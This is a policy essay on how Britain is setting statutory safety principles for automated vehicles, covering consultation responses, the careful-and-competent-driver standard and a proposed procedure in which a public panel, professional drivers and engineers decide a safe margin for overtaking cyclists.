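Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government's safety principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The government has to consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement of principles before ministers can authorise any vehicle. Later revisions need no such approval and take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

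PACTS (2024), a road safety body, called the standard a high bar. It noted that the government had already promised a principle on equality and fairness to protect vulnerable road users.

### Eighty responses and ten principles

The government began its work on the principles with a call for evidence, open from 10 June to 1 September 2025. Its summary of the results, also titled *Automated vehicles*, counts 80 responses, only 15 of them from individuals. The 65 organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups or academic institutions. The 39 questions, many of them technical, may have discouraged people from replying.

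Other respondents did raise disabled people's concerns. They doubted whether sensors would recognise wheelchairs, guide dogs or people who move in unusual ways. Of those who answered the question, 85% wanted a fairness principle. But a wheelchair user might have raised problems that an insurer wouldn't think of.

The government consulted the public on ten draft principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, explains where most of the principles came from.

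| Draft principles | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Follow traffic law and the Highway Code; keep control; respond to hazards; adapt to road and weather; behave predictably; interact safely with all road users | Behaviours named in the call for evidence and the public workshops |
| Improve road safety for all, with no disproportionate increase in risk to any group | The Act, and the fairness principle proposed in 2025 |
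| Interact safely with emergency services | Not explained |
| Operate only within design limits; take account of the territory | Added by the department to cover features specific to automated vehicles |

The examiners' framework gave the department a method more than any particular principle. It set a precedent for assessing driving by behaviour, an approach the workshops also supported.

Industry's influence is clearest in how high the standard is set. The Act allows a standard equivalent to or higher than that of a careful and competent driver, and the draft chooses equivalent. The department argued, largely as industry respondents did, that nobody had defined a higher standard, that it would go beyond the planned international rules, and that it would delay deployment. Many other respondents thought the standard too low, and a DG Cities survey cited in the paper suggested that a higher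 one could significantly increase public support. The workshops gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, but the reasons for going no higher came mostly from the companies that would have to comply, even though this is the question the public has the strongest claim to decide.

### Why there is no numerical target

One respondent and one workshop participant suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Collisions also become known only after a vehicle is on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise it.

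The first problem is serious, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose human drivers kill or seriously injure someone once every 10 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars ten years if each drove 30,000 miles a year. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

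This is a good argument against using crash rates to authorise vehicles. It doesn't apply to numerical standards for behaviour, such as a minimum gap of 1.5 metres, which an assessor can measure on a single pass. The first draft principle indirectly includes some of these standards because it covers the Highway Code as well as the law. It may even make the Code's advice on cyclists apply more strictly to an automated vehicle than to a human driver.

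### Objections and the latest position

Some respondents in 2025 objected that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, with less independent scrutiny than new medicines receive. A few wanted more democratic scrutiny of how the government would use the principles. Others warned that automated vehicles vary less than human drivers and might therefore be consistently wrong in certain situations.

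The law firm Stewarts also criticised the draft's wording in its response to the consultation, as Clinch and Chamberlayne of the firm describe. It argued that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, not just "seek" to do so, and that being "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard. The second point is stronger, because a developer could plausibly call a 1.2-metre pass considerate. A strict duty to minimise risk, however, would keep every vehicle parked, as in Mobileye's garage example.

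techUK supports the draft but wants more guidance on applying it. It also asks for a public guide to where the wider regulations deal with concerns that the principles leave out, such as cyber security. Another omission is explainability, meaning how well people can find out why a vehicle acted as it did. The department thinks other regulations are a better place for it.

The department was due to start analysing the responses in October 2026. The minister, Lightwood (2026), says in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

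### American and international plans

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also planning rules based on behaviour. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency will ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and will set tests for them. It wants to finish before President Trump's current term ends. The plan follows incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses.

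NHTSA wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle complies. Britain's draft leaves more to the assessor's judgement. A fixed test with a cyclist at 9 mph would be easier to enforce, but a developer could tune a car to pass it and neglect cyclists who wobble.

The planned United Nations regulation on automated driving systems also requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It covers the manufacturer's safety management, test methods and safety case. In June 2026, the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Several respondents to the British call for evidence wanted no requirements beyond the regulation's. Common rules would lower costs but leave each country's public less room to demand a higher standard.

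### A combined procedure

These arguments suggest dividing the work by the kind of judgement each decision needs. The public would set the aims and the acceptable risks, professional drivers would draft rules for manoeuvres, and engineers would formalise them. Members of the public would then review contested cases. This review goes beyond Savulescu and colleagues' procedure, in which the public contributes before the experts deliberate.

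In the cyclist example, a panel of drivers, cyclists and people who neither drive nor cycle might start with the safety margin for crossing a solid line. Asking them how much risk is acceptable would probably fail, as it did in the London workshops. Specific options are easier to discuss. In the table below, the road lengths come from the earlier calculation of the instructor's pass, and the figures for waits and crashes are invented.

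| Margin after the pass | Clear road needed | Average wait | Head-on crashes per 100 million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 170 metres | 15 seconds | 8 |
| 2 seconds | 194 metres | 25 seconds | 2 |
| 4 seconds | 243 metres | 60 seconds | 1 |

Raising the margin from one second to two adds about 278,000 hours of waiting over 100 million passes and prevents six crashes, or about 46,000 hours per crash prevented. Raising it from two seconds to four adds about 972,000 hours and prevents one more. People can have a view on whether either exchange is worthwhile without knowing how to drive. If the panel accepts the first and rejects the second, the margin is two seconds.

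Professional drivers then write the rest of the rule. They decide what counts as a steady cyclist and when the car should drop back if a van appears. They would also have supplied the estimates in the table, with help from crash researchers.

Engineers turn the draft into measurements and priorities, and list every choice the draft left open. One such choice might be what the vehicle should do if the cyclist speeds up from 9 to 11 mph during the pass. The drivers can advise on whether finishing the pass or dropping back is safer, but the department would have to decide whether finishing is legal.

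Finally, the panel watches recordings of situations where people disagree with the rule or with each other. A cyclist doing 12 mph with a long queue behind is an obvious choice, since rural drivers and non-drivers in the workshops wanted different things. The panel could recommend changing the 10 mph limit in the exception, but the car would stay behind the cyclist until Parliament or ministers changed it.

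Britain already has parts of this procedure in its public workshops, its adapted examiners' framework and Parliament's vote on the principles. The draft includes no public review of individual manoeuvres, although a few respondents to the call for evidence suggested focus groups on individual incidents. Ministers will instead publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform.

### Where the division breaks down

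Some engineering choices involve value judgements that the engineers may not notice. Suppose a sensor's measurement of the gap can be wrong by 10 centimetres either way. If the software requires a measured gap of 1.5 metres, some cyclists will get only 1.4. If it requires 1.6, everyone gets at least 1.5, but the car waits more often. Choosing between these settings trades safety against delay, just as the panel's decision did, but an engineer might leave the choice off the list because it looks like a question about sensors.

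The panel also depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely, for the same reason that the department rejected a numerical target. If a two-second margin led to six crashes per 100 million passes instead of two, going to four seconds would prevent five crashes at about 194,000 hours of waiting each, and the panel might have chosen differently. The panel would therefore do better to say how many hours of waiting it would accept to prevent a crash. Specialists could then adjust the margin as evidence improved, without changing the panel's decision.

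Baum's question of standing applies to the panel too. A rider on a low handcycle may want more room than other cyclists, and children cycle too but may have no seat on the panel. Organised groups could also try to influence the result. Twenty coordinated letters added to the 80 responses of 2025 would have made up a fifth of the total. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum proposes countering harmful manipulation with a mix of ethics and governance. For the panel, this would include choosing members by lot and publishing who had briefed them.

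The review stage is the easiest to weaken. Companies hold the recordings, and a company that chose which ones to show could leave out its cars' worst passes of cyclists. An independent body would have to choose the recordings, with access to cyclists' complaints as well as the vehicles' logs. If a neural network drives the car, there may also be no written rule for the panel to correct. Developers could retrain the network on the panel's verdicts or add a written limit that overrides it, but they would then have to test whether the car's behaviour had changed on roads the panel never saw.
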